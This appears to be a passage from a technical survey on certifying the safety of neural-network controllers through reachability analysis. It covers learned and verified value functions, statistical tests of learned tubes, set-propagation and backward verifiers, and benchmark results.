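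On the taxiing task, each step took 0.032 seconds, and the filter kept the aircraft on the runway under an attack that made it leave the runway without the filter. The safety proof assumes that, near the edge of the safe set, the range is small enough for one steering direction to work for every state in it. The aircraft has to check this condition as it drives. The margin for ordinary error comes from calibration after training, so here too the guarantee depends on how well a finite set of images represents the rest.

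Paudel and Borquez name RoVer-CoRe as the closest earlier work. Their error bound changes with the estimator's current uncertainty, so it can shrink when the sensors provide good information. The certificate holds with a chosen probability, such as 99 per cent, at each instant, but the probability of staying safe for the whole run can be much lower. For a car with three state variables, all of them estimated, the Hamilton-Jacobi equation has nine variables: the three estimates and the six distinct entries of their covariance matrix. Paudel and Borquez therefore solve it with DeepReach instead of on a grid.

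## Policy tubes without a grid: simulation and verified neural value functions

A grid for six state variables needs terabytes of memory, so larger systems need another way to find the policy tube. Three options are to simulate the closed loop, to train a neural network as the value function and prove that it is valid, or to test a learned tube on random starting states. Researchers developed many of these methods for optimal control, but much of the mathematics also works for a fixed policy.

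### Learning a controller and simulating it

In 2018, Rubies-Royo and colleagues replaced the grid with a learned controller and a simulator. They considered systems whose velocity depends linearly on each control and each disturbance. The Hamiltonian is then also linear in each control, so the best value for a control is always one of its two limits, which is called *bang-bang* control. A small neural classifier can learn to choose between the two limits.

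Training runs backwards in time. From each of many random states, a program simulates one short step with all controls at their lower limits, then lets the classifiers already trained for later steps choose the controls for the rest of the simulation. For each control, it repeats the simulation with that control at its upper limit during the first step and records which outcome was better. The program uses these records to train one classifier per control for the current step, then moves one step earlier. Simulating the finished controller from any state gives the value at that state.

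In the simulated examples, the system must reach a goal while avoiding obstacles. Without disturbances, the computed reach-avoid set lies inside the true one no matter how many mistakes the classifiers make, because every simulated success comes from an actual control signal.

For a point moving in a plane, the grid solver took 20 seconds and the classifiers took 10 minutes. For a wheeled robot with four state variables and 121 grid points per axis, the grid solver took 3 days and the classifiers took 30 minutes. The second comparison is out of date, because Weekly and Bayen's solver would need roughly 15 seconds for a grid of this size if computing time is proportional to the number of updates. The classifiers are still useful in higher dimensions, where training took about an hour for quadrotor models with six and seven state variables.

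A learned disturbance removes this guarantee because it may not be the worst one. Rubies-Royo and colleagues show this with a six-variable quadrotor model, which splits into three parts small enough to solve exactly on a grid. When they trained the controller against the known worst disturbance, the computed bounds on its tracking error contained the exact bounds. With a learned disturbance, the computed bounds came close to the exact ones but did not contain them.

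With a fixed policy, there is no controller to learn, so only the simulation remains. An engineer could still train classifiers to choose the disturbance. Each simulated failure would be one the disturbance could actually cause, so the failing states would form a subset of the policy tube. The simulations could therefore find failures but not prove any state safe.

### Value networks with a proof

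Yang and colleagues train a network $V_\theta$ to represent the value function of a fixed policy, then prove that its safe set is valid. Their sign convention is the reverse of the one used so far: $h(x)\le0$ means that a state is safe, so $h$ corresponds to $-l$, and a value of zero or below means that the policy stays safe. If $f_\pi(x)$ is the state one time step later, the discrete-time equation given earlier becomes

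$$V(x)=\max\{h(x),\,V(f_\pi(x))\}.$$

There is no final time, so $V(x)$ is the highest value of $h$ over the whole future.

Without a final condition, the equation has too many solutions. Any constant at least as large as the maximum of $h$ satisfies it, for example. Yang and colleagues therefore begin with a discounted version,

$$V(x)=(1-\gamma)\,h(x)+\gamma\max\{h(x),\,V(f_\pi(x))\},$$

which has a unique solution for $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Discounting gives distant failures too little weight. Suppose that $h$ is $-1$ until the system fails and $+1$ from then on. With $\gamma=0.9$, the value used in training, a state $k$ steps before failure has the value $2\cdot0.9^k-1$. At seven steps this is $-0.04$, so the state counts as safe.

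The proof does not require $V_\theta$ to solve either equation. It checks two conditions at every state in a box:

$$V_\theta(x)\le0\ \Rightarrow\ h(x)\le0,\qquad\qquad V_\theta(x)\le0\ \Rightarrow\ V_\theta(f_\pi(x))\le0.$$

The first condition, *constraint satisfaction*, is that every state in the claimed set is safe. The second, *forward invariance*, is that the next state is also in the claimed set. By induction, a system that starts in the set is safe at every time step, provided it also stays in the box. Neither condition covers the motion between time steps.

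The scalar example shows that this requires little accuracy. Let $h=|x|-2$ and $V_\theta=|x|-c$, with each step lasting 0.1 seconds. With $c=0.6$ the second condition fails, because one step takes the system from $0.6$ to about $0.61$. With $c=0.5$ both conditions hold, and the claimed set contains every state from which the loop stays safe forever. Both also hold with $c=0.3$, but the claimed set then covers only 60 per cent of those states. A network that is positive everywhere also passes, because its claimed set is empty, so training has to keep the set large as well as valid.

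It proceeds in three stages:

1. *Pre-training* fits the network to the discounted equation on random states.
2. *Adversarial training* uses gradients to search for states that violate either condition, and adjusts the network at those states. The search follows the edge of the claimed set, where most violations are.
3. *Verification-guided training* begins when the search finds nothing more. An exact solver either proves both conditions or returns a violation, which sends the network back to the second stage.

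Removing violations also tends to remove nearby safe states. To limit this, Yang and colleagues look for safe states just outside the claimed set whose next state lies inside it, and train the network to include them. A valid set stays valid when such a state is added.

The exact solver handles *mixed-integer linear programs*, which are systems of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a ReLU neuron has input $v$ and output $z$, and bound propagation has shown that $a\le v\le b$, with $a<0<b$. The neuron then becomes

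$$z\ge0,\quad z\ge v,\quad z\le b\,\delta,\quad z\le v-a(1-\delta),\qquad \delta\in\{0,1\}.$$

$\delta=1$ forces $z=v$ and $\delta=0$ forces $z=0$, so the encoding is exact. To check forward invariance, the solver searches for a state with $V_\theta(x)\le0$ and $V_\theta(f_\pi(x))\ge0$. If no such state exists, the condition holds throughout the box, apart from the solver's rounding errors.

The number of on-off combinations can double with each neuron, so the networks have to be small. The value networks have two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and the check contains each network twice, once for the current state and once for the next. Verifying such a network for a system with four state variables could still take more than two hours. Yang and colleagues reduce this time by training the network so that neighbouring states switch on the same neurons, which leaves fewer linear pieces to examine.

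They obtained verified networks on all nine of their benchmark tasks, which have two to six state variables. The claimed sets contained between 40 per cent (robot arm and cart-pole) and 96 per cent (pendulum) of the truly safe states, estimated from 100-step simulations. The final proof took between half a second and about five minutes.

The policies, however, are much simpler than the value networks. Eight tasks use a linear policy with output limits, like the clipped $-2x$ of the scalar example. Only the robot dog has a trained neural policy, and there Yang and colleagues fit a single network to the recorded motion of the whole closed loop, so the proof doesn't include the policy network itself. They also replace nonlinear dynamics and constraints with ReLU networks, so the proofs use the original equations only for the double integrator (a mass pushed along a line) and the lane-keeping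 car.

In principle, the same program could include a ReLU policy, but it would need more on-off variables. A bounded disturbance $d$ is also easy to add if the next state depends on it piecewise linearly, because the solver can search over $d$ and $x$ together.

### Finding more violations at once

Gradient search returns isolated violations and can miss whole groups of them. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* replaces it with randomized decision trees that divide the state space into boxes and identify those where violations are common. Training then draws many examples from these boxes. The same mixed-integer solver performs the final check, so missing a box can delay the proof but not invalidate it.

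The table compares the two searches, with averages over three random initializations. Coverage is the share of truly safe states in the verified set.

| Task | Coverage, gradient search | Coverage, enumeration | Total time, gradient search | Total time, enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 96.94% | 97.39% | 4 min | 2 min |
| Unicycle | 94.26% | 94.59% | 97 min | 21 min |
| Cart-pole | 45.94% | 45.02% | 139 min | 33 min |
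| Robot arm | 49.02% | 69.87% | 133 min | 29 min |
| RoboRacer | timed out | 61.62% | – | 29 min |

Only the robot arm shows a clear gain in coverage over a completed baseline. On the cart-pole, boxes fit the curved edges of the unsafe region poorly, and enumeration only saves time. It is unclear what the 150-minute time limit applied to. The baseline's times on the robot arm have a standard deviation of 172 minutes, so at least one run must have exceeded the limit. This makes the RoboRacer timeout weaker evidence than it seems.

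RoboRacer is a one-tenth-scale model car that must avoid obstacles. Its verified network acts as a *shield* for an ordinary path-following controller. At each step, the shield predicts the state the controller's command would lead to. If that state is in the verified set, the car executes the command; otherwise a backup policy takes over. The proof concerns the backup policy, a linear regulator whose steering command is clipped to the permitted range. The guarantee assumes that the ReLU model of the car under this policy is exact throughout the verified set.

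In five simulated runs with random obstacles, the shielded car never collided. The car collided in all five runs with the path-following controller alone, and in four with the backup policy alone. The backup policy's collisions do not contradict the proof, because the proof assumes a corridor of constant width and a start inside the verified set, while the simulation adds obstacles, measurement errors and a steering delay of 0.11 seconds.

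The shielded car also brakes when its predicted state is outside the verified set, but the verified model does not include braking. The experiment does not separate the effect of braking from that of the rest of the shield. At 95 per cent confidence, five runs without a collision are consistent with a collision probability of up to 45 per cent. A physical car later drove around six obstacles on a previously unseen track.

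### Bounding the error in continuous time

Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, verify a learned value function for the continuous-time equation. Their work uses the original sign convention, where a positive value is safe. The network $V_\theta$ has to be smooth, so that the equation's *residual*,

$$r=\partial_tV_\theta+\min\{0,H(x,\nabla V_\theta)\},$$

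exists everywhere. It would be zero for an exact smooth solution. Suppose that $|r|\le\varepsilon_2$ at every state and time, and that $V_\theta$ differs from $l$ by at most $\varepsilon_1$ at the final time. Then

$$|V_\theta-V|\le\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2\,(T-t).$$

The comparison principle gives a short proof of the lower bound on $V$, which is the half needed for safety. Let $W=V_\theta-\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2(T-t)$. This function has the same gradient as $V_\theta$, but its time derivative is larger by $\varepsilon_2$, so its residual is at least zero. At the final time, $W\le l$. Hence $W$ is a subsolution and cannot exceed $V$, so states where $W$ is positive are safe as long as the bound on $r$ holds everywhere the system can go.

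To prove the bound, Solanki and colleagues use dReal, a program that searches continuous ranges of states and times for a violation of a formula. Any violation it finds becomes new training data. Their method is for the game between control and disturbance, and their worked example is the double integrator. For a fixed policy, one can replace $H$ with $H_\pi$ without changing the proof. This removes the maximum over $u$ from the formula but adds the policy network, which may make the search much slower.

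It may also be impossible to make $\varepsilon_2$ small. The value function has ridges where a trajectory makes its closest approach at two different times, and a smooth network has to round them off. Near a ridge, $r$ can then stay well above zero however long the network trains. This does not affect safety, because the proof that $W\le V$ uses only the lower bound on $r$. An engineer who needs only a safe tube can therefore check only the lower bound.

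### Training towards the safe side

DeepReach penalizes positive and negative residuals equally, so its errors can fall on either side. ConDR, the method of Givens and colleagues, penalizes them unequally. It represents the value function as

$$V_\theta(x,t)=l(x)-(T-t)\,\mathrm{softplus}(N_\theta(x,t)),$$

where $N_\theta$ is a network and softplus is a smooth function that is always positive. This form satisfies $V_\theta\le l$ and the final condition automatically. Training then pushes $\partial_tV_\theta+H$ up to a margin $\varepsilon$ above zero. The exact solution of this shifted problem lies between $V-\varepsilon(T-t)$ and $V$. A further term in the training loss discourages values that are lower than necessary. In a test without it and without a margin, the network classified every state as unsafe.

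Givens and colleagues tested ConDR on a pursuit between two aircraft. With three state variables, the trained network wrongly classified 0.09 per cent of unsafe states as safe, compared with 0.22 per cent for DeepReach. With six variables, the rates were 0.06 per cent for ConDR and 1.23 per cent for DeepReach. They also used the networks as safety filters for a quadrotor with 13 state variables, starting from states not known to be safe. The collision rate was 5.2 per cent with ConDR and 8.1 per cent with DeepReach.

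These errors can occur because the theorem covers the exact solution of the shifted problem, which the trained network only approximates. On the four test systems, ConDR violated the required inequality at 1 to 3 per cent of sampled points. A bound on the largest violation over all points would be enough to correct the tube, but random sampling cannot establish such a bound.

ConDR optimizes over the control, but its theorem also holds with $H_\pi$ because it relies only on the comparison principle. With $H_\pi$, however, the reason for one-sided training is different. For optimal control without disturbances, *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (Jang and Xiao, 2026) proves that a Lipschitz function that satisfies the equation almost everywhere lies on or above the true value function, so even a perfect fit at almost every point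 can classify unsafe states as safe.

A fixed Lipschitz policy removes this bias. Suppose that $W$ is Lipschitz, equals $l$ at the final time and satisfies the tube equation for $H_\pi$ almost everywhere. Without disturbances, $W$ never exceeds $l$, never decreases along a trajectory, and stays constant while it is below $l$, so it equals the minimum of $l$ over the rest of the trajectory, which is $V^\pi$. With disturbances, $W$ cannot decrease along a trajectory under any disturbance signal, so $W\le V^\pi$ and any bias is towards safety. But trained networks never fit the equation this well, and their errors can have either sign, so one-sided training is still useful for a fixed policy.

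### Testing a learned tube on random states

Statistical checks do not require analyzing the network. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, correct a DeepReach tube using simulations of the controller derived from it. They find the highest learned value among states from which the controller fails, and accept only states with higher values as safe. A single failing state with a high learned value can therefore rule out a large part of the safe set.

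Their later method tolerates some failures. In Lin and Bansal (2023), *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, the test draws $N$ independent states from the claimed safe set and simulates the controller from each. If $k$ runs fail, one chooses $\varepsilon$ so that

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}\le\beta.$$

The left side is the probability of seeing at most $k$ failures if a share $\varepsilon$ of the set were unsafe. With confidence $1-\beta$, the unsafe share is therefore at most $\varepsilon$. Lin and Bansal derive this bound from scenario optimization, which replaces a condition on all cases with a condition on random samples, and also from conformal prediction.

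They apply it to three cars that must avoid each other, a system with nine state variables. Allowing 731 failures in about 3.7 million runs enlarged the accepted set from 56 to 81 per cent of the state space. The guaranteed safe share of that set fell only from 99.999 to 99.974 per cent.

DeepReach is designed to find the best control, but the test applies to a fixed policy. The simulations use the controller that DeepReach produced, and the proof first bounds that controller's failures. The proof then extends the bound to the best control, which does at least as well. This last step is unnecessary for a policy tube, which concerns only the fixed controller.

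The claimed set doesn't have to come from a neural network either. For the taxiing aircraft, 688 successful runs from random states outside a computed tube would show, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that at most 1 per cent of the states outside the tube are unsafe. At 6 seconds per run, the runs would take 69 minutes, compared with 6.5 hours to compute the tube.

Lin and Bansal also use simulations to improve the value function. They retrain the network on the lowest value of $l$ along each simulated trajectory, or on the corresponding score when the system must reach a goal. The network then learns the value function of the fixed controller instead of the optimal one. For a rocket that must land while avoiding no-go zones, the original network yielded no set that met a target of 99.99 per cent. After retraining, the accepted set covered 19 per cent of the state space.

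Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, run such a test during operation. In a simulated race between two drones, with 12 state variables in total, their program picks a small ball of states at the edge of a region it has already tested. It simulates a fixed learned policy from 158 states in the ball. If any run fails, it shrinks the ball and tries again. This took 47 milliseconds on average. The final batch shows, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that at most 10 per cent of the ball is unsafe. Lin and Bansal's formula would require only 66 runs for this result. Neither number of runs accounts for the repeated attempts, and Smith and colleagues leave a guarantee for the whole procedure to future work.

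Like the conformal guarantees for learned models, all these guarantees permit a small cluster of unsafe states, which a controller may visit often. A shield can make such visits more likely because it intervenes only at the edge of the claimed set, where a learned value function is most likely to have the wrong sign.

Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work. Covering them would require optimizing over disturbance signals from each sampled state instead of running a single simulation from it.

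## How set-propagation verifiers treat the same loops

Set-propagation tools compute with sets of states instead of random samples. Like Gupta and Hwang's forward tube, the computed sets contain every state the loop can reach from the initial states, so the policy is safe if none of them intersects the failure set. If one does, the policy may still be safe, because the sets also contain states the loop never reaches.

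### One control period at a time

In each control period, the verifier first bounds the network's output over the current set. It then propagates that set through the dynamics, using the bounds on control and disturbance, and the result becomes the current set for the next period.

Consider the scalar loop without disturbance, with $x$ starting anywhere in $[0.1,0.3]$. The first neuron is active throughout this interval, so $\pi(x)=-2x+\max(0,\,2x-0.5)$. The velocity $x+\pi(x)$ falls from $-0.1$ at $x=0.1$ to $-0.25$ at $x=0.25$, then rises to $-0.2$ at $x=0.3$, so its true range is $[-0.25,-0.1]$.

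The simplest tool stores one interval for the state and another for the control. The control lies in $[-0.5,-0.2]$, and adding the two intervals gives $[-0.4,0.1]$ for the velocity. Neither endpoint can occur. For example, $-0.4$ combines the state $0.1$ with the control $-0.5$, but the network outputs $-0.5$ only when the state is at least $0.25$.

This error compounds with each step. With steps of a tenth of a second, $x^+=x+0.1\,(x+\pi(x))$, the first step gives $[0.06,0.31]$ instead of the true $[0.09,0.28]$. After 16 steps the upper end is $2.16$, beyond the failure limit of 2. The true set after 20 steps is $[0.012,0.039]$, so separate intervals cannot verify this loop even though it brings every initial state close to zero.

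CROWN replaces each neuron by linear bounds. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give them for a ReLU neuron whose input $v$ ranges from $a<0$ to $b>0$:

$$\alpha v\ \le\ \max(0,v)\ \le\ \frac{b\,(v-a)}{b-a},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

The second neuron's input $2x-0.5$ ranges from $-0.3$ to $0.1$. With $\alpha=0$, its output lies between $0$ and $0.5x-0.05$, and therefore

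$$-x\ \le\ x+\pi(x)\ \le\ -0.5x-0.05.$$

Over $[0.1,0.3]$ this gives $[-0.3,-0.1]$. The improvement comes from keeping the bounds as functions of $x$, so that the drift can cancel part of the control before the tool computes the extremes. Choosing $\alpha=0.5$ instead makes the lower bound the constant $-0.25$ and the range exact.

For a deeper network, CROWN works backwards from the output. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons and replaces each neuron with its upper or lower bound, depending on the sign of the weight. It then rewrites the result in terms of the previous layer's neurons and repeats the process until only the input remains. Li and colleagues note that this takes about as long as computing a gradient.

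If the bounds are still too loose, the tool can split the set. Halving $[0.1,0.3]$ and halving the right-hand part again leaves three intervals on which each neuron is always on or always off, so the bounds become exact. Li and colleagues process tens of thousands of these pieces in parallel on a graphics processor.

The state update must also account for how the velocity depends on the state. Adding a tenth of the velocity range $[-0.3,-0.1]$ to the state interval ignores this dependence and gives $[0.07,0.29]$, which is too wide. Substituting the linear bounds into the whole update gives $0.9x\le x^+\le0.95x-0.005$, and these bounds yield the true set, $[0.09,0.28]$. In this example the result stays exact for all 20 steps.

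A forward calculation can prove safety for an unlimited time if it establishes forward invariance, the property that Yang and colleagues check for their value networks. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of test for controllers that divide the state space into boxes and issue one fixed command in each. For such controllers, a tool splits its sets along the box boundaries and doesn't have to approximate the network.

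### Zonotopes and Taylor models

With several state variables, a box also loses the relation between them. If each step rotates a square of states by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around the rotated square has twice its area. After eight steps the true square is back where it began, but the computed box has 256 times its area. The taxiing aircraft's weaving is such a rotation in the scaled coordinates introduced earlier.

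A *zonotope* records the relations. It is the set of all points

$$c+\sum_i\alpha_i\,g_i,\qquad -1\le\alpha_i\le1,$$

with a centre $c$ and fixed vectors $g_i$. Two quantities that contain the same factor $\alpha_i$ vary together. In the scalar example, let $x=0.2+0.1\alpha$. If we bound the second neuron by two parallel lines of slope $0.25$, the control and velocity are

$$u=-0.3875-0.15\,\alpha+0.0375\,\beta,\qquad x+u=-0.1875-0.05\,\alpha+0.0375\,\beta.$$

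The new factor $\beta$ covers the gap between the two lines. Most of the uncertainty in $x$ cancels because the state and the control share $\alpha$.

| Treatment of the network and state | Computed range of the velocity |
|---|---|
| Intervals for every neuron and the state | $[-0.5,\,0.2]$ |
| Exact interval for $u$, separate interval for $x$ | $[-0.4,\,0.1]$ |
| CROWN with $\alpha=0$ | $[-0.3,\,-0.1]$ |
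| Zonotope with a shared factor | $[-0.275,\,-0.1]$ |
| CROWN with $\alpha=0.5$ | $[-0.25,\,-0.1]$ |

Every step adds factors, so tools regularly merge the small ones, which loses some of the dependence. *Polynomial zonotopes* also allow products of factors, so they can represent curved sets.

A *Taylor model* is a polynomial in the initial state and time, plus an interval that covers everything the polynomial misses. It suits plants in continuous time. Digital controllers usually use a *zero-order hold*, which keeps the command constant between one reading of the state and the next. During that period, the tool inserts a guess for the trajectory into $x(t)=x_0+\int_0^t f\,ds$, obtains a better one, and repeats. It then proposes an error interval and runs the integral once more. If the resulting error fits inside the proposed interval, the true trajectory does too. In the scalar example,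 two rounds give

$$x(t)\approx x_0+\Big(t+\frac{t^2}{2}\Big)(x_0+u),$$

with an error below $0.00005$ after a tenth of a second. Almost all of the uncertainty therefore comes from the network.

The dependence can still be lost when the two methods are combined. According to Shen and Chou, earlier tools typically converted the Taylor model to a box before bounding the network. Their program, DiffReach, gives CROWN's upper and lower bounds the same slope, as in the zonotope calculation above, so the result is again a Taylor model.

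Taylor polynomials also have a limit that raising their degree does not remove. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, prove that a Taylor expansion can cover a set only out to about the distance from the expansion point to the nearest point in the complex plane where the function becomes infinite. For $\tanh(10x)$ expanded at zero, that distance is $\pi/20\approx0.157$, and it shrinks as the function gets steeper. Chebyshev polynomials don't have this limit because they are fitted to the whole interval instead of its centre. For $1/(1+25x^2)$ on $[-1,1]$ at degree 10, the Taylor enclosure is about 30 million times as wide as the true range, while the Chebyshev enclosure is 1.3 times as wide. The advantage depends on wide sets and functions of this kind. On purely polynomial dynamics, the two methods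 gave identical results in 280 paired runs.

### What current tools can verify

The ARCH workshop runs a yearly comparison of verifiers on the same hardware. The latest, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), applies four tools to 12 control loops. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, CROWN-Reach combines CROWN with Taylor models, JuliaReach combines Taylor models for the plant with zonotopes for the network, and immrax uses intervals and polytopes. The table gives the times for successful proofs by every tool except immrax.

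| Control loop | State variables | Horizon | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 10 s | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | not verified |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 1 s | not verified | 67 s | 825 s |
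| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | not verified |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 10 s | 227 s (smaller initial set) | not verified | no result |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | not verified | no result | not verified |

The number of state variables is a poor predictor of how hard a loop is to verify. CORA verified the 12-variable quadrotor in half a minute but failed on the docking spacecraft, which has four variables. The size of the initial set matters at least as much. The unicycle's initial positions fill a square 0.05 units wide, whereas six of the quadrotor's variables each span 0.8 units. CROWN-Reach had to split the quadrotor's initial set into 1,024 pieces, and JuliaReach could verify the quadrotor only with each of those six ranges shrunk to a hundredth of its width.

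Training can matter more than the choice of tool. Both navigation controllers have two hidden layers of 64 neurons, but the robust one, which was trained on sets of states instead of single points, was easier to verify with every tool that verified both.

The cart-pole's controller reads the state every 0.02 seconds, so a verifier must propagate the set through the network 500 times to cover 10 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that this repetition makes the enclosures too loose. CORA succeeded only when the initial set was reduced to 40 per cent of its original width in each direction, which left less than 3 per cent of its volume.

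For the docking spacecraft, they blame the nonlinear safety rule, a speed limit that rises with distance from the target. The small initial safety margin may also contribute. In the worst corner of the initial set, the spacecraft moves at 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403, so even a very good enclosure has little room for error. JuliaReach succeeded after the range of initial velocities was halved, which leaves a much larger margin. CORA's computed set also grew rapidly although its simulations stayed stable, so the safety rule is not the only difficulty.

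Finding a failure is usually quicker than proving safety, because one rigorously enclosed trajectory that violates the safety specification is enough to prove the failure. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each took less than 7 seconds to find one for the airplane model, which has 12 state variables.

The verification result can depend on the controller's timing. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified a single pendulum whose controller holds each command for 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, models the network as acting continuously, and the same controller violates the specification under that model.

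VerticalCAS, a collision avoidance system that issues climb and descent advisories, tests the tools on a policy whose output jumps. It uses nine networks followed by an argmax. At each control step, CROWN-Reach checks that the argmax selects the same advisory throughout the current set. The pilot may respond with any of several accelerations, but the tools always take either the middle one or the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. With an initial vertical speed of $-22.5$ feet per second, the middle choice is safe and the other is not. Since each advisory depends on the state, getting closer every second may not be the worst strategy over ten seconds. A proof for either choice therefore does not cover every possible pilot.

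The networks remain small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The set of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025, but JuliaReach has become faster and now takes 14 minutes instead of 40 to complete its proof for the double pendulum.

Shen and Chou's DiffReach uses parallel hardware to extend the approach. It computed 100 steps for six coupled quadrotors, with 72 state variables in total, in 0.2 seconds. On average, its position ranges were 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 simulations. The simulations underestimate the true ranges, so DiffReach's ranges are closer to the true ones than this ratio suggests.

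Longer horizons are harder for set-propagation verifiers. For a single quadrotor with a neural controller, at five times the horizon of the main experiments, 42 per cent of the runs ended with sets of infinite volume. Among the other runs, the median volume was 18.6 times the sampled volume. Splitting the ranges of the three orientation angles reduced the share of runs with infinite sets to 24 per cent and the median to 6.2 times the sampled volume. Because both medians exclude the infinite sets, they understate the volume in a typical run.

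### Working backwards through a network

A ReLU network has no inverse, so a verifier working backwards from the failure set can't simply invert the network to find the states where it issues a dangerous command. A ReLU neuron outputs zero for every negative input, and a layer's weight matrix may map many inputs to the same output. The scalar controller, for instance, outputs $-0.5$ for every state above $0.25$.

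Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, found a way to use only forward bounds on the network. They look for the *backprojection set*, which contains the states that the given policy leads to a target in a stated number of time steps. For a linear plant, one step works as follows:

1. Ignore the network and find a box that contains every state from which *some* admissible control leads to the target.
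2. Compute CROWN's linear bounds on the network over this box.
3. Find the smallest and largest value of each state variable for which a control between those bounds leads to the target. These values form a smaller box, which contains the backprojection set.

Both searches are linear programs. The smaller box then serves as the target for the step before.

Suppose the target in the scalar example is $[2,2.2]$ and the time step is 0.1 seconds, so that $x^+=1.1x+0.1u$. If $u$ can take any value between $-1$ and $1$, the first box is $[1.727,2.091]$. The network outputs $-0.5$ throughout this box, so the second search gives the exact backprojection set, $[1.864,2.045]$. After 20 such steps the lower edge is at $0.723$, while the continuous loop's tube begins at $0.703$. The time step causes this difference.

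The first box matters because CROWN's bounds are tight only on small regions. Bounding the network over $[-2.2,2.2]$ instead would give the interval $[1.826,2.2]$ after one step, twice as wide as the exact set.

With more state variables, the boxes themselves cause error. In a test with a double integrator and a small network, the fastest version of the method ended with a box 25.5 times as large as the smallest box around the true set. Keeping the constraints from all later steps and splitting the region reduced the ratio to 5.7.

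In the clearest demonstration, a robot with two position coordinates drives towards an obstacle and passes above or below it, depending on where it starts. A forward tool that stores one convex set per step must include the space between the two routes, which contains the obstacle, so it cannot prove that the robot avoids a collision. The backprojection sets stay close to the obstacle and contain none of the initial states, which proves that the robot avoids it. The forward calculation took 0.5 seconds and the backward one 2 seconds. Splitting the initial set exactly where the routes divide would help the forward tool, but Rober and colleagues expect this to be difficult in practice.

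The computed sets for a nonlinear version of the robot extended to the right, away from the initial states, which revealed a design fault. The robot's network outputs a heading between $0$ and $2\pi$, and both ends of that range mean "to the right". The correct output is near $0$ just above the horizontal axis and near $2\pi$ just below it. Because the network is continuous, its output must pass through $\pi$ in between, which means "to the left" and steers the robot into the obstacle from the far side. With headings from $-\pi$ to $\pi$, the fault would have been on the side where the robot starts.

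The largest example was a linear quadrotor model with six state variables. Splitting the region only where it helped and using faster linear programming cut the computation time from 3,796 to 28 seconds. The first backward set already lay inside the target, which made the problem easier because no further steps were necessary. The target contains only states in which no velocity component exceeds 1 unit per second, so the proof does not cover a faster quadrotor inside the obstacle. It also does not cover collisions between time steps, which are one second apart.

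### Exact sets for linear plants

If the plant is linear and the network uses ReLU, exact backprojection sets are possible. On a bounded region, the points $(x,\pi(x))$ form a finite collection of flat pieces. A *hybrid zonotope* can represent them all at once:

$$\big\{\,c+G\alpha+H\beta:\ \alpha_i\in[-1,1],\ \beta_j\in\{-1,1\},\ A\alpha+B\beta=b\,\big\}.$$

The factors $\beta_j$ take only two values, so they can record whether each neuron is on or off. The equations relate each neuron's output to its input.

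To go back one step, we keep the points $(x,u)$ of this set for which the plant's next state lies in the target, then drop $u$. Linear maps, intersections and projections of hybrid zonotopes are also hybrid zonotopes, so the calculation introduces no error. It also doesn't require inverting the network, because the set pairs each input with its output.

The computational difficulty arises when we use the set. Every step adds about one two-valued factor per neuron, and each factor can double the number of pieces. Twenty steps of the scalar loop produce 40 factors and up to $2^{40}$ combinations, about a trillion. Almost all are empty. For the right-hand failure limit, only one is nonempty, because every trajectory that fails there stays above $0.25$, where both neurons are on. But a solver has to establish this, and checking whether the set contains an initial state requires solving a mixed-integer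 linear program, like those Yang and colleagues solve to verify their value networks.

### FABRIC: states that may and states that must reach the target

Exact sets of this kind are not available for nonlinear plants. For systems with disturbances, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) distinguish two backward sets in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*. One contains the states that *may* reach the target, meaning that at least one disturbance leads there, and the other contains the states that *must* reach it, meaning that every disturbance does.

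In the scalar example with $|d|\le0.2$, the states that may reach $[2,2.2]$ in one step are $[1.845,2.064]$ (the may-set), and those that must reach it are $[1.882,2.027]$ (the must-set). As with Gupta and Hwang's tubes, a cautious approximation overestimates the may-set when the target is an obstacle to avoid and underestimates the must-set when it is a goal to reach.

To bound the may-set, FABRIC encloses each nonlinear term of the dynamics between piecewise-linear bounds. A mixed-integer program then finds the smallest and largest value of each state variable. FABRIC searches within the resulting box for tighter bounds and repeats this up to ten times. An earlier method, DRIP, introduced this refinement for linear plants. In the scalar example above, the refinement would turn the loose interval $[1.826,2.2]$ into the exact one in one repetition, because the network is constant there. Unlike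 Rober and colleagues' method, the refinement requires no limits on the control.

For the must-set, the program proposes a box and accepts it only if a forward calculation shows that all its states end in the target. The most successful variant tests sample points, then looks for a large box among the points that end in the target.

Akinwande and colleagues tested the method over five backward steps. For an attitude controller with six state variables, the may-set had a volume of 125, compared with 373,000 for the nonlinear version of Rober and colleagues' method. The second figure is 63 per cent of the operating region, so the older method ruled out little more than a third of it. Part of the gap is due to the experimental setup, because the older method often hit its limit of 900 seconds per solver call and used a coarser approximation of the dynamics.

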